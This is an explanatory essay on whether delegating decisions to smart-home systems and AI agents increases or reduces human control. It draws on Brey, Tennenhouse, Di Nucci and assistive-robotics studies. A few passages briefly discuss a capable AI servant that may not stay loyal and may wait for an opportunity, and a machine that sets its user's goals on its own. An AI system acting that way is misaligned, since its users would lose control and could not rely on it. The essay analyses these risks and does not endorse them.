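# Does delegating control to intelligent machines increase or decrease human control?

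## Ambient intelligence and the meanings of control

Ambient intelligence is a vision of surroundings filled with networked computers that recognise people, infer what they want and act on it. In such a home, the lights come on at the brightness the owner likes, and the refrigerator orders the groceries. Its designers promised people more control over their environment, but their designs also require people to hand over decisions they used to make themselves. In *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence*, the philosopher Philip Brey (2006) asked whether people gain more control than they lose. The question still applies because AI agents, which are software systems that take actions for a person as well as give answers, now do some of the work that designers once planned for the refrigerator.

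### The technology and its origins

Brey describes ambient intelligence as a combination of two technologies. Ubiquitous computing puts processors into furniture, clothes, kitchen equipment and toys and links them over a wireless network, so the computer is no longer a separate machine on a desk. Intelligent user interfaces adapt to one person's patterns of behaviour, which is called profiling, and to the situation, which is called context awareness. The situation includes who is in the room, whether they are working or idle, and perhaps whether they sound stressed. Sensors collect the data and algorithms draw inferences from it. A smart object is an everyday thing with sensors, software and a network link that can act on its own inferences without waiting for a command. The dispute about control starts from this ability to act without a command.

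Brey's article opens with a scenario that illustrates how far the ambition went. A refrigerator has tracked what a family eats. It makes a shopping list, collects prices from five supermarkets, sends the order to the cheapest and directs the mother there, where a full trolley is waiting. She adds three items herself, on impulse.

Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon, in *The AMI innovation narrative*, trace the term "ambient intelligence" to a presentation that Eli Zelkha and Brian Epstein, of the firm Palo Alto Ventures, gave at the electronics company Philips in June 1998. A draft speech from the same month, *Script for Digital Living Room Conference Keynote* (1998), sets out the reasoning. It ranks human needs by how much attention they require. Writing a letter takes conscious thought, walking takes very little, and the circulation of the blood takes none, although it matters most. According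 to the script, regular and predictable needs should not require attention, so technology should move from an "explicit, instructional model to an implicit, anticipatory one". The script also describes a television Philips had built that viewers could talk to in ordinary language. People who tested it did not want to converse with it, and several of them said, "I want to command it like a dog, not another person." The script gives no numbers, but the anecdote suggests that some people who welcomed less effort still wanted to give the orders.

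An advisory group to the European Commission took up the idea in 1999, and it became the leading theme of the EU's information technology research for 2002 to 2006. Brey puts the funding at 3.7 billion euros. Punie (2003), in *A social and technological view of Ambient Intelligence in Everyday Life*, gives 3.6 billion for the programme as a whole and notes that Microsoft alone spent about as much on research every year.

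Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon conclude that the promise of intelligence had largely failed. In their account, the expected breakthrough in artificial reasoning did not arrive, and smartphones met many of the needs in the original scenarios without anticipating them. By the time Streitz, Charitos and colleagues published *Grand challenges for ambient intelligence and implications for design contexts and smart societies* (2019), the term "ambient intelligence" had lost ground, while products sold as "smart" had become widespread.

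AI agents have since revived the ambition in a different way. According to *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), users may now authorise an agent to compare products, complete forms, summarise messages, draft replies and coordinate bookings inside their own accounts. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that older automation worked within a fixed set of actions and a predefined workflow, whereas people give agents broader and more open-ended tasks. An agent starts from authority granted by its user, while a smart room starts from a sensor reading. In both cases the software then chooses steps that the person has not specified.

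### Control gained by giving it away

Brey notes that proponents say ambient intelligence will give people more control over their environments, because those environments will respond better to their needs and intentions. But this control is supposed to come from delegating control to machines. In his words, "control is to be gained by giving it away". He asks whether people gain more control this way than they lose.

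Hardly anyone disputes that ambient intelligence involves handing some control to machines. Punie, a researcher at the Commission's own research centre, had already written that users would have to delegate some control and decision power to software agents to benefit from them. McCarthy (2010), a critic, called relinquishing human control to machines a core feature of these environments. The disagreement is over whether people gain more control than they lose. Brey lists several ways in which they gain control and several in which they lose it. David Tennenhouse of Intel, whose argument Brey contrasts with his own, was certain that the gains outweigh the losses.

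The phrase is a contradiction only if "control" means the same thing both times it occurs, and an example from the Philips script shows why it need not. The company made a voice-operated remote control for video recorders so that people could speak the channel, start time and end time instead of pressing buttons. This did not help, because people did not want to program a recorder at all, by voice or by hand. They wanted to say "Record me Seinfeld tonight". A viewer who can say that no longer chooses the channel and times, but is more likely to get the programme.

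### Four senses of control

*Direct control* means deciding and carrying out each step oneself. A viewer who enters the channel and the times has direct control. So does a viewer who speaks them aloud, because speaking changes the effort involved but the viewer still makes the decisions.

*Supervisory control* is setting goals and limits, watching the results and stepping in when needed. The term comes from engineering, where Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as the human activity of "initiating, monitoring, and adjusting processes in systems that are otherwise automatically controlled". Someone may do one of these without the others, such as starting a process and never looking at it again, or watching it closely with no means of changing it. Streitz and colleagues think automation is now eroding both supervisory and direct control,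 so that people are ceasing to be operators, supervisors or in charge at all. They want users to be able to set the degree of automation.

*Control over outcomes* is the degree to which what happens matches what the person wants, whoever does the work. An accidental match is not control. A passenger who happens to like the driver's route, for example, does not control the car. The case for calling it control is much stronger when the result depends on what the person wants, so that a different wish would have produced a different result. A passenger whose driver goes wherever she asks has a good deal of control over where she ends up, without touching the wheel. Claims that delegation increases control usually rely on this sense of the word, and they are only as strong as the result's dependence on what the person wants.

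People have *control over their own judgement* when they form their own beliefs, wants and decisions without another party settling them. Brey distinguishes this from control over the environment and links the two to Isaiah Berlin's two concepts of freedom. He applies Berlin's labels inconsistently, defining positive freedom as being one's own master and then, a few sentences later, pairing it with control over the environment, so the plain descriptions are safer. He worries that even an obedient machine is "in a way, our master" if it can tell people what they want and what they should decide. Whether deferring to such a machine also deprives people of autonomy, or self-government, depends on how one understands autonomy.

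### The heating system

In a house with a hand-operated valve on each radiator, a resident who feels cold gets up and turns the valve. Residents have complete direct control over the heating but only moderate control over outcomes, because the house is cold when everyone comes home, and the heat runs all day if somebody forgot to turn it down.

Brey describes a heating system that switches off when nobody is at home and on when someone returns, and that sets the temperature of each room based on inferences about the users and the situation. The residents' direct control drops to almost nothing. Their control over outcomes rises if the inferences are good, since the rooms are warm at the right hours and nobody has to get up to adjust the heating. It falls if the inferences are bad. For example, a resident with a fever wants 23 degrees, but the system keeps the room at 19 because its profile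 is based on weeks when the resident was healthy.

How much supervisory control the residents keep depends on the designer. They would keep a good deal of it if the system displayed its current target, let them set a minimum and had an override that worked at once. If the system were a sealed box, they would have no supervisory control and, without the valve, no direct control either.

The effect on judgement is subtler. A system with a profile effectively indicates whether a resident is cold, which the valve never did. She may see on the display that 19°C is supposedly her comfortable temperature and decide that she cannot really be chilly. If she instead overrides the system, or puts on a jumper because she would rather save gas, she is still using her own judgement.

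The effect of delegation on control is harder to assess when two people share a home. Brey expects a shared system to calculate some mean of its users' preferences. Suppose one resident prefers 18 degrees, the other prefers 22, and the system settles on 20. If the first resident used to set the temperature, the system moves it two degrees away from what they want and two degrees closer to what the other wants. The total mismatch is still four degrees. Delegation has shifted control over outcomes from one person to the other, so one cannot say whether "human control" increased without specifying whose.

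People's feeling of control can also differ from the control they actually have. Brey quotes the writer Milon Gupta, who was relieved that his heating was "dumb", because dumb things give their owners the feeling of always being in control. Someone who adjusts the heating with a valve can have that feeling even when the house is too cold.

### Delegating control and losing it

Delegation means handing a decision or task to another party to act on one's behalf. For software, *Babysitting AI Agents* defines it as a transfer of the authority to carry out tasks for a user. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), also includes responsibility, accountability and clear boundaries in its definition. Under both definitions the authority is borrowed, and although a person who delegates a task by definition gives up direct control over it, they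 lose control in a fuller sense only when they can no longer limit that authority or take it back.

Limits on delegated authority can be exact. In a worked example in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a user called Alice lets an agent trade up to 50,000 dollars between two set times, and the permission lapses automatically at the second. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes other limits, including permissions that hold only under stated conditions (such as within one region), a cap on how many times one agent may pass the authority on to another, and a requirement that several people approve. Zhang and Xu define a delegation right as revocable and limited in scope, and distinguish it from the transfer of an account, which changes who holds the entitlement. An authorisation that its giver could never withdraw would be hard to tell from a transfer. These are all proposals for how delegation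 ought to work, and they do not show that the products people use meet the standard.

Even a well-defined delegation has gaps, because withdrawing permission affects only future actions. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks by how far they can be reversed. A draft email can easily be discarded, but a sent email or an executed trade has effects that may be impossible to undo. When Alice's permission lapses, the trades already made remain in place. Heating mistakes are less serious, since the worst result is usually an uncomfortable evening.

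People also neglect powers they still have. *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001), which contains official scenarios for the European programme, describes an office worker named Dimitrios who wears a device that answers his calls in an imitation of his voice and decides which ones deserve his attention. It puts off his wife for a while before deciding that she is urgent. Dimitrios programmed part of the device himself at the start and meant to update the settings from time to time, but he never did, although nothing stops him from changing them. He can still revoke the delegation, but he has stopped supervising it, so the device keeps acting on an old description of what he wants. Ducatel and colleagues asked that ordinary people keep the "off-switch" within reach, since such technology could easily become a matter of "them controlling us".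 An off-switch lets people withdraw control from a device, but Dimitrios could have one and still not realise that his settings were out of date.

Brey's question has drawn three kinds of answer. The first is that delegation increases control, because people who stop tending to small tasks get more of what they want and have attention left for things that matter more to them. The second is that it decreases control, because the machine's mistakes, other parties' interests and the habit of deferring to the machine reduce control more than the convenience increases it. The third is that the effect depends on what the person hands over and how well they can monitor, correct and end the arrangement.

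## Brey's account of how control is gained and lost

Brey's article offers material for all three answers. It was published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2005, although his preprint gives the year as 2006. Brey lists the ways smart surroundings increase and reduce people's control, then asks whether good design could keep the gains and eliminate the losses.

The refrigerator in the article's opening scenario is a useful test case because every entry on both lists applies to it. Brey took the scenario from *Ambient Intelligence* by Raisinghani, Benoit, Ding and colleagues (2004), which promises convenience, savings of time and money, and "a more empowered computer". Brey asks whether the mother who owns the refrigerator also has more power.

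### Three gains

Smart surroundings can make voluntary action easier. Brey's example is a stereo that starts at a snap of the fingers, which is easier to control than one whose owner has to walk over and press several buttons. Similarly, the mother might say "milk" to add it to her shopping list. Refrigerators already on sale offer something similar. According to Samsung's instructions, owners of its Family Hub models open a list on the door's screen, select the items, tap a button to buy, choose a delivery service and follow the steps to pay. This gain in control involves no paradox, because the owner saves effort but still decides what to buy and approves the purchase.

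Surroundings can also give people detailed, personal information that helps them act more successfully. A mother standing in a shop could check whether she has eggs at home. SamMobile (2026) describes a Samsung refrigerator that uses a camera and Google's Gemini AI to keep a running list of the food inside and its location. A refrigerator in the same range now reads food labels and tracks eating habits, according to SoyaCincau's *Samsung’s Smart Fridge Now Reads Food Labels With Cloud AI* (2026). The mother again makes the decision herself, but she relies on what the system shows her, so if the list leaves out the eggs, she buys a second box.

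The last of Brey's three ways of gaining control requires no deliberate act. The refrigerator works out what the family has eaten, writes the list, compares prices and sends the order. This is the only case in which the mother gains control by handing over a decision, so the paradox depends mainly on it. Brey words this claim more cautiously than the other two, writing that the technology "may be seen as" conferring control in this way.

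The caution is reasonable, because this may not be a gain in control at all. In *Automatic for the people*, a master's thesis on smart surroundings, Kruijsen (2008) distinguishes "servant" systems, which carry out tasks people give them, from "associate" systems, which infer people's desires from their behaviour and act on them. In Kruijsen's view, a servant system can raise or lower control, while an associate system lowers it even when it recognises the desires correctly.

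Much of this disagreement comes from different senses of the word "control". Kruijsen is right that the family has no direct control over an order that the refrigerator composes and sends without asking. But the family does have control over the outcome if it would have received different groceries had it wanted different ones. A design can fall between the two kinds of system. Samsung's *Meet the AI Family Hub™+* advertises a "smart reorder" function that owners can set up through the voice assistant Alexa. This is something like a standing order at a shop, because the owner gives an instruction at the start and then does nothing when each purchase falls due.

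### Three losses, or four

A smart object may act against its user's wishes because it draws a wrong inference about the user, something the user did, or the situation. The refrigerator is wrong about the user if it attributes to the mother the yoghurt that her lodger eats. It is wrong about an action if it records a mouldy cheese she threw away as eaten and orders another. It is wrong about the situation if it orders a full week's food the day before the family goes on holiday.

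Cameras that recognise more kinds of food would not prevent any of these mistakes, because in all three examples the system could identify the food correctly and still make the mistake. Samsung noted that, as of April 2025, its refrigerator camera could recognise 37 food items and might list others as unknown. SamMobile reports that the Gemini-based model recognises many more, which does improve the shopping list.

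The next loss of control Brey describes can occur even when the object does what the person wants in the end. It may tell people how to act, read unintended meanings into their behaviour, and make them negotiate before they get their way. Suppose the mother stops buying biscuits because she wants to eat fewer of them. The system treats the empty shelf as a shortage and adds biscuits to the order every week, and each time she deletes them. The delivery is always right, so she still controls the outcome, but she now has a weekly chore that she didn't have with an ordinary refrigerator.

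Brey says people also feel psychological pressure when they go against an object that supposedly understands their needs well. He thinks some people will spend time learning how smart objects work to "outsmart" them, as the mother would if she left an empty biscuit packet in front of the camera. Gupta, who was glad that his heating was dumb, feared that devices nobody could see would be "psychologically obtrusive". Part of this is a loss in the feeling of control, which Brey does not separate clearly from the rest. Deleting the biscuits from the order takes effort whatever she feels, but the pressure to leave them in affects her only if she believes that the system may know better.

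The user's profile may also reflect the interests of third parties. In the scenario, the refrigerator sends the order to the cheapest of five supermarkets. If one chain had paid the manufacturer to be ranked first, the family would spend more and might never find out. A dairy might pay for its brand to count as the family's usual yoghurt. Brey says that in such cases the object acts on needs that a firm has assigned to the user.

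Commercial interests already affect smart refrigerators in a milder form, through advertising. Rogelberg (2025), in *Samsung confirms it will begin showing you advertisements*, reported that Samsung planned to show advertisements on the screens of some refrigerators that cost 1,800 dollars or more. An advertisement does not change the shopping order, and the owner can ignore it. At first, owners who turned the advertisements off also lost other functions of the same widget, including the weather forecast, until an update separated the two, according to Android Authority's *Samsung has finally seen the light about ads on its smart fridges* (2025). Samsung's *How to turn off ads on a Family Hub smart fridge* now directs owners to a switch in the settings menu. The early version shows how a manufacturer can leave users a choice and still make one of the options less attractive.

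The last entry on Brey's list is surveillance, in which third parties collect data through smart objects and use it to harm or control the person. He calls it the fourth type of loss but postpones it to his section on privacy, so his list has four losses while his discussion of control covers three. Surveillance differs from third-party interests, although both involve outsiders, because third-party interests reduce control by changing what the object does. A refrigerator could order exactly what the family wants and still send a record of what they eat to an insurer.

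### Lists without weights

Brey lists four losses of control and three gains, but this count does not show that the losses are greater. He gives no sizes or probabilities, and nearly every entry states what "may" happen. The count also depends on how finely the entries are divided. Listing wrong inferences about the user, the action and the situation separately would produce six losses without any change in the technology.

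*Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1969) measures a society's political freedom partly by "the number and importance of the paths" that remain open to its members. Brey's lists supply something like the number but leave out the importance. Suppose the refrigerator saves the mother forty minutes a week and gets two items in fifty wrong. She loses very little if the errors are a spare jar of mustard and the wrong shape of pasta, but the same error rate is serious if one of them is a peanut snack and her daughter has a peanut allergy. The value of the forty minutes varies too, since someone who enjoys choosing food may not regard them as a saving.

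A designer also can't simply keep the entries on one list and delete those on the other, because some of them have the same cause. The sensors that tell the mother what is in her refrigerator also produce the record that an insurer might want. Letting the refrigerator act without a command saves her effort, but it also makes wrong inferences more serious. If the refrigerator only displays information, a wrong inference shows her an error on a screen, but if it can place orders, the same inference leads to an unwanted delivery and a charge on her card.

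Brey ends his discussion of freedom by saying that the technology has a "serious potential" to enhance it and a "strong potential" to limit it, without weighing one against the other. His pessimism rests on two further arguments, one about whether designers can avoid the losses and one about what would happen if their machines became very good.

### The designers' ideal

Advocates of ambient intelligence reply that well-designed systems only add to control. Brey turns this reply into a test with three conditions:

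- The system is always, or nearly always, right about what its users need and intend.
- Users can easily modify or correct what it does.
- Third parties can neither influence its knowledge base nor get at private information.

The three conditions correspond fairly closely to the losses. Accurate inference would prevent the unwanted actions, easy correction would shorten the negotiations, and closing the system to outsiders would deal with both third-party interests and surveillance. A refrigerator that met all three would give the mother the gains with very few of the losses, but Brey thinks it unlikely that designers can build one.

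On accuracy, he argues that the ideal seems to require an advanced form of artificial intelligence that did not exist when he wrote. People often have difficulty working out what they want, so the computer would have to know their needs better than they do. Some proponents thought that computers could achieve this by collecting enough data over a long enough time. Brey leaves that possibility open, and sets against it the view of the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle that computers lack a true understanding of situations. (He returned to part of this problem with a colleague in Søraker and Brey (2007), *Ambient Intelligence and Problems with Inferring Desires from Behaviour*.)

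Brey also considers letting users write their own profiles, but this is of limited help because people cannot predict their preferences in every future situation and because preferences change. This point still holds, although his remark about the AI of his day is out of date. However good the software is, a mother who writes down her household's tastes today cannot say what her eight-month-old daughter will eat at two. Brey concludes that smart objects that have to guess what people want will often get it wrong.

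Brey accepts that designers could in principle build objects that serve only their users and not third parties. He doubts that they will, mainly because firms were developing the technology to learn about customers and sell to them. Shared objects raise a separate problem, unrelated to commerce. In the heating example, two residents wanted different temperatures, so the system could not satisfy both even if it served only its users.

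Brey never examines the condition about correction in the same way. He mentions, following an article by Jürgen Bohn and colleagues, that objects which enforce other people's policies should at least have a manual override, but he does not ask whether easy correction is achievable in general or how much it would help. This gap matters because correction can partly make up for inaccuracy. The mother can fix two errors in fifty in a few seconds if the refrigerator displays its order the evening before and lets her remove an item with one tap, but the same errors cost her money if it orders without notice from a shop that accepts no returns. Designers therefore need not make a machine "nearly always right" when people can easily notice and undo its mistakes.

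Brey could answer that he already counts having to correct a machine as a loss. Somebody who checks fifty items every week spends some of the effort she saved by not writing the list, and if she checks less carefully, she will miss some errors. Easy correction limits the harm from mistakes, but how well that makes up for the lost convenience depends on how often the machine errs and how much each error matters. Brey leaves both questions open.

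### Half-witted or super smart

Brey then supposes, for the sake of argument, that designers have made objects that nearly always predict what people want. Such objects might well use algorithms so complex that no one could explain their conclusions. A system might infer that its user wants to hear a 1920s jazz tune at high volume, or to order two hundred bottles of Chardonnay, and be able to give no reason. A user who believes that she wants something else must then decide whether to rely on her own judgment or on the device, which may or may not be more accurate. Brey argues that as the objects get better at predicting what people want, people may understand them less and therefore trust them less.

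Brey argues that users "end up losing control" whether smart objects are "half-witted" or "super smart". Half-witted objects often act against their users' wishes. If the objects are super smart, nobody can hold them to account, and users have to distrust either the machine or themselves.

Brey supports the second half of the dilemma with a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, from a conversation with Doug Riecken published in Communications of the ACM (1994). Minsky recalled "the old paradox of having a very smart slave". An owner who keeps the slave from learning too much limits its usefulness, but one who lets it become the smarter of the two may no longer be sure that it puts the owner's interests before its own.

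Brey uses Minsky's worry to express a different one, that users cannot follow the machine's reasoning. Minsky's own worry is that the owner cannot count on the slave's loyalty. A refrigerator could choose groceries by a method nobody understands and still serve only the family, or it could follow an easily understood rule that favours whichever supermarket pays its manufacturer. A year of good orders is a fair reason to trust an obscure method, but it is much weaker evidence that a clever servant is loyal, because the servant may be waiting for an opportunity.

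Many household tasks also allow a comfortable position between the two extremes, contrary to the dilemma's assumption. A refrigerator that reorders milk whenever less than half a litre remains will usually be right, and anyone can see why it acted. Brey's argument is stronger for more open-ended tasks. Planning a family's meals for a month requires many more inferences, and a system that did it well might be hard to explain.

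His step from not understanding a machine to not trusting it is weaker. People take medicines without being able to describe how they work, because doctors recommend them and because they have worked before. A good record could support trust in a smart object in the same way, but it cannot show whether a particular decision is right. If the refrigerator has been right 98 times in 100, the mother still does not know whether the order for two hundred bottles is one of the exceptions. An override would let her cancel the order but would not help her decide whether to do so. An explanation might help, for instance if it mentioned the wedding party she had agreed to host.

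Brey's conclusion that users lose control "in both cases" also covers two different losses. With the half-witted machine, people get less of what they want, so their control over outcomes falls. With the super-smart machine, they may get nearly everything they want, but they risk losing control over their own judgement because they begin to doubt their view of what they want. A person could reasonably accept one of these losses and refuse the other.

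### The difficulty over positive and negative freedom

Brey describes this difference using Berlin's terms, negative and positive freedom, but he swaps them. For Berlin, negative freedom concerns the area within which a person can act without interference from others. Positive freedom concerns the source of control, and it comes from the wish to be one's own master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* contrasts how many doors are open with going through the right doors for the right reasons. In a 1962 television interview, reproduced in the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin said that on the positive view it hardly matters how much control there is, as long as one exercises it oneself or through one's own representatives.

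Brey's definitions agree with this. He writes that negative freedom means that "no one stands in your way" and positive freedom means that "no one tells you what to think". But he links positive freedom to control over the environment and negative freedom to control over one's own thoughts and decisions, although his definitions suggest the reverse. He repeats this reversal in his conclusion, where he says that smart objects may limit negative freedom by telling people what to believe and decide. By his own definition, that is a threat to positive freedom.

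Brey's conclusion would be consistent if "positive" meant the power to get things done and "negative" meant the absence of interference with one's mind, but these meanings do not fit the definitions he gives.

Swapping the two labels does not fully repair the argument either, because Berlin's negative freedom is narrower than control over the environment. It concerns obstruction by other people, and Berlin writes that "mere incapacity to attain a goal is not lack of political freedom". If the refrigerator fails to order milk because of a faulty inference, the mother has less control over her groceries, but nobody has interfered with her. She has a better case for saying that someone has interfered if the refrigerator leaves out the milk because a rival producer paid for the omission. Berlin's negative freedom therefore applies much more directly to third-party interests than to a machine's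 errors, although both reduce control over outcomes.

Without Berlin's labels, Brey's conclusion is that smart surroundings can increase people's control over outcomes by responding to their needs, and can reduce it through errors or by serving other parties' interests. They can also increase or reduce people's control over their own judgement. A machine that correctly infers someone's needs and tells her about them may improve her understanding of herself, a benefit that Brey mentions only in his conclusion and not in his list of gains. The refrigerator's records might show the mother that she eats far less fruit than she thought. If the records are wrong and she believes them, she will have a false picture of herself. Brey thinks she may lose some freedom even when they are right, if she lets the machine judge for her.

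## The case that delegation increases control

Only one of the gains on Brey's list comes from handing over decisions, and he worded it cautiously, but others have defended it more confidently. Some computer scientists argue that people now have too many machines around them to direct each one personally, and that the machines are too fast for people to keep up with. Some philosophers argue that people can control something without personally directing it.

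### More computers than anyone can operate

Tennenhouse directed the information technology office of DARPA, the American military's research agency, before moving to Intel. By his figures in *Proactive Computing* (2000), about 150 million of the more than eight billion new processors that year would go into laptops, desktops and servers. Computers that wait for a person to type something therefore made up about 2 per cent. Most of the other processors went into vehicles, robots and everyday objects, where they could sense and change their surroundings with no person in between.

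Researchers had nonetheless spent forty years on interactive computing, in which a person gives a command and waits for the response. Tennenhouse wanted them to turn to "proactive" computing, in which machines act on what their sensors detect. He gave two reasons why people could not remain a necessary step between the sensor and the action.

One reason is the number of machines. He expected networked computers to outnumber people by a hundred or a thousand to one, and thought it reasonable to plan for millions of software agents per user. Giving one second of attention to each of a million agents would take a user eleven and a half days. The other reason is speed. Many of these systems have to respond faster than a person can, and because their actions often change the conditions they are sensing, they must sense and act again at once. They could not work if a person had to approve each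 step.

Tennenhouse concluded that people should move "above the loop", where they would supervise and set policy. In one design he described, a control system keeps a machine within broad limits that engineers know to be safe, and less predictable software works out the details inside those limits. He added that engineers still needed to invent technologies that would sustain human control over large populations of agents.

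The article sets aside questions of delegation, safety and accountability, and it never compares the control people gain with the control they lose. Brey thought Tennenhouse was certain of a net gain in control. He credits Tennenhouse with the argument that people would be "glorified input/output devices" if they stood between a computer and its environment, and that they can control important tasks better by delegating unimportant ones, but that wording is Brey's. Tennenhouse himself made a narrower claim that is harder to deny, which is that people cannot do this work at the required speed and scale. It follows that anyone who wants such systems must give up direct control over them, but not that people will have more control overall.

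In *Comparing autonomic and proactive computing*, Want, Pering and Tennenhouse (2003) come closer to the idea that delegation saves people's attention for better uses. They describe devices competing for human attention, which they call increasingly scarce. They want people to supervise systems rather than operate them or leave them to run entirely by themselves. The user would be involved only when a critical decision came up. Their example is ordinary central heating, which follows set temperatures for morning, day, evening and night until somebody who feels hot or cold overrides it. They admit that most decisions are harder than choosing between "too hot" and "too cold".

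They also describe Labscape, a project with the University of Washington in which sensors track the chemicals, vessels and staff in a microbiology laboratory and software writes up the experiment. Scientists sometimes leave a step out of their notes, and then only skilled staff can trace what went wrong. With Labscape, scientists would still make every decision about the experiment and would know more about what happened in it.

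Want and colleagues preferred supervision to full automation partly because they thought pure artificial intelligence was out of reach in the near future. That reason weakens as AI improves. Anyone who wants to keep a human supervisor over a very capable system needs another reason, such as the user's claim to decide what the system is for.

### Antilock brakes

Tennenhouse mentions antilock brakes as a faster-than-human system that was already in wide use, with "surprisingly good results". They are a simple example of how people can gain control of a machine by giving up control of part of it. A driver who brakes hard on a wet road may lock the wheels. A locked wheel slides and hardly responds to steering, so the car carries straight on whichever way the driver turns. Drivers used to learn to pump the pedal to prevent this, but nobody can pump it fast enough, or brake each wheel separately.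 An antilock system measures the speed of the wheels. When a wheel is about to lock, the system reduces the pressure on its brake, lets it turn again and restores the pressure, many times a second, so the driver can still steer.

With antilock brakes, the driver gives up control over exactly how hard the brakes grip and can no longer lock the wheels, even on purpose. In return, the driver can steer around an obstacle while braking. This increases the driver's control over outcomes, because the driver still decides whether to brake and where to go. On gravel or loose snow, however, antilock brakes can lengthen the stop, because a locked wheel digs in and may stop the car sooner.

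Stopping a car is an important task, so the example of antilock brakes goes further than the argument that Brey attributes to Tennenhouse. Drivers delegate this task because the machine does it better, whether or not they have something more important to do. But antilock brakes are an unusually easy case. Nearly every driver wants the same thing from them and presses the pedal when they want it. A refrigerator that orders food has to infer both what its owners want and when they want it.

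### The control paradox

In *The Control Paradox* (2020), Di Nucci, a professor of bioethics at the University of Copenhagen, applies the argument to delegation in general. The paradox in the title is that people often introduce technology to improve their control over a task, and then fear that it will take control away from them.

He had already argued in a guest essay about military drones, GAEI's *Are drones out of control?* (2016), that the fear is often mistaken because delegating control normally increases it, whether the delegate is a person or a system. One of his examples is a bicycle lock. While he works in his office, the lock gives him more control over his bicycle than standing guard would, because it does the job better than he could, and it leaves him free to do other things. Spinellis (2026), in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, similarly argues that people should judge delegation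 to AI agents as they judge delegation to employees and suppliers, by looking at the task and the controls.

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) gave the philosophical basis for this view in an earlier chapter, *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, which distinguishes the activity of controlling from control as a capacity. A guard who watches the door of a bank all night while thieves break in from underneath is controlling, but has no control. An adult out for a walk has control of her steps without attending to them. As people master a skill they attend to it less, so greater control often comes with less controlling.

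Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's chapter also sets conditions for control. Suppose the corridor lights in a university department switch on automatically. In their view, the members of the department control the lights if they took part in the decision to install them and could reverse it at a later meeting. If the administrators imposed the lights and the members have no say, the members have no control, even if the lights suit them perfectly. The test for drones is stricter. A political leader who approved autonomous drones but has no shut-down button may be responsible for what they do, but no longer controls them. The two philosophers also recommend direct control when automatic behaviour might conflict with a person's wider goals, or when outsiders might take it over.

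Given these conditions, the word "normally" is an important qualification in Di Nucci's claim. A bicycle lock makes no decisions, and its owner has the key. The example would be much less reassuring if the lock opened for anyone whose habits resembled the owner's, or if the manufacturer could open it remotely. In DataEthics' *Bioethics Professor*, an interview about health care, Di Nucci also sets a limit on delegation, saying that machines should help with work they do better than people but should not take over.

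Di Nucci compares technology with representative democracy. Citizens delegate power to representatives to be better governed, but many then feel powerless and neglected. He suggests that their lack of direct control may help explain populism, and he thinks a better understanding of delegation could be part of the solution. Innerarity (2022) makes the same comparison in *Controlling the desire for control*, writing that people find technology incomprehensible and that politics has become so complex that it seems incompatible with popular sovereignty. Innerarity considers it reasonable to want control over both machines and politicians, as long as people still get the benefits they expect from them.

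The comparison supports Di Nucci up to a point. A population that voted on every regulation would have direct control but often little idea what it was voting for. However, voters can dismiss their representatives, and journalists and opposition parties watch them between elections, while a family with a sealed heating system has no such protection. The feeling of powerlessness is also not always a misunderstanding. If representatives ignore what a group wants, that group really has lost control over outcomes, and understanding delegation better will not restore it.

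### Whether the paradox disappears

As with the video recorder, giving the two kinds of control separate names resolves the contradiction. The driver gives up direct control over brake pressure and gains control over where the car goes.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, give a definition that explains how this is possible. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Some goals serve others, as setting the brake pressure serves the goal of missing a pedestrian, and a person can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. They also hold that control is always relative to a particular person or group, which fits the earlier case of two residents who want different temperatures.

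Brey's question remains a practical problem, because distinguishing the two kinds of control shows that delegation can produce a net gain but leaves open whether a given machine does. A refrigerator that orders the wrong food, for example, takes direct control from its owners without giving them any of the other kind in return.

Control gained through delegation, unlike direct control, also lasts only as long as the machine works and keeps following its user's wishes, so the user needs a fallback. In a car, for example, the ordinary brakes normally still work if the antilock system fails. A machine can also take away control at the higher level, by setting its user's goals instead of serving them. This would happen if the refrigerator decided that the family should eat less meat and ordered accordingly.

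### People who never had direct control

People lose much less by delegating when they have no direct control to give up. Someone who cannot reach or grip a radiator valve loses nothing when a machine takes over the heating. Brey himself mentions that ambient intelligence may help disabled and elderly people gain more control over their environment. *Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving* (2007) says that devices that respond to brain signals may be the only way for completely paralysed people to gain control over basic aspects of daily life.

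Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* that people with severe motor impairments often rely on carers, which limits their independence and their sense of control. The paper cites research suggesting that assistive robots can give people a greater sense of control, make them feel less needy and allow them more time alone. These people were already delegating tasks to carers, and they can direct a robot without having to ask a favour.

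Douglas and colleagues tested how much a robot should do by itself by having 30 healthy adults direct robots in a simulated kitchen, using eye movements and brain signals. In the most manual mode, participants steered the robot and chose each object and action. In a shared mode, they chose a destination and the robot found its own way there, but they still chose the objects and actions. In the fully automatic mode, they chose only a food or drink.

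Participants rated the automatic mode best for effort, ease and speed. They rated the manual mode worst for performance, ease and sense of agency, the feeling that one's own actions are causing what happens. So participants felt least in control in the mode that gave them the most direct control. Noisy brain signals probably explain much of this, since each extra command was another chance for the system to misread one. After a failed grasp, participants in the manual mode also had to select the object and give the command again, while in the automatic mode the robot kept trying. However, the automatic mode offered only meals that the designers had defined in advance. The shared mode performed about as well and preserved a similar sense of agency without that restriction.

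Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, found the opposite pattern when people had a joystick. Their 24 participants guided a robot arm towards an object, and the software mixed their commands with the robot's:

movement = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

The participant steered alone at α = 0, and the robot chose the direction at α = 1, although the arm still moved only while the participant used the joystick. As α rose, the arm took shorter paths and participants felt less in control. Longer paths went with a stronger sense of agency (correlation 0.52), but some participants had a nearly ideal path and still rated their sense of agency above neutral.

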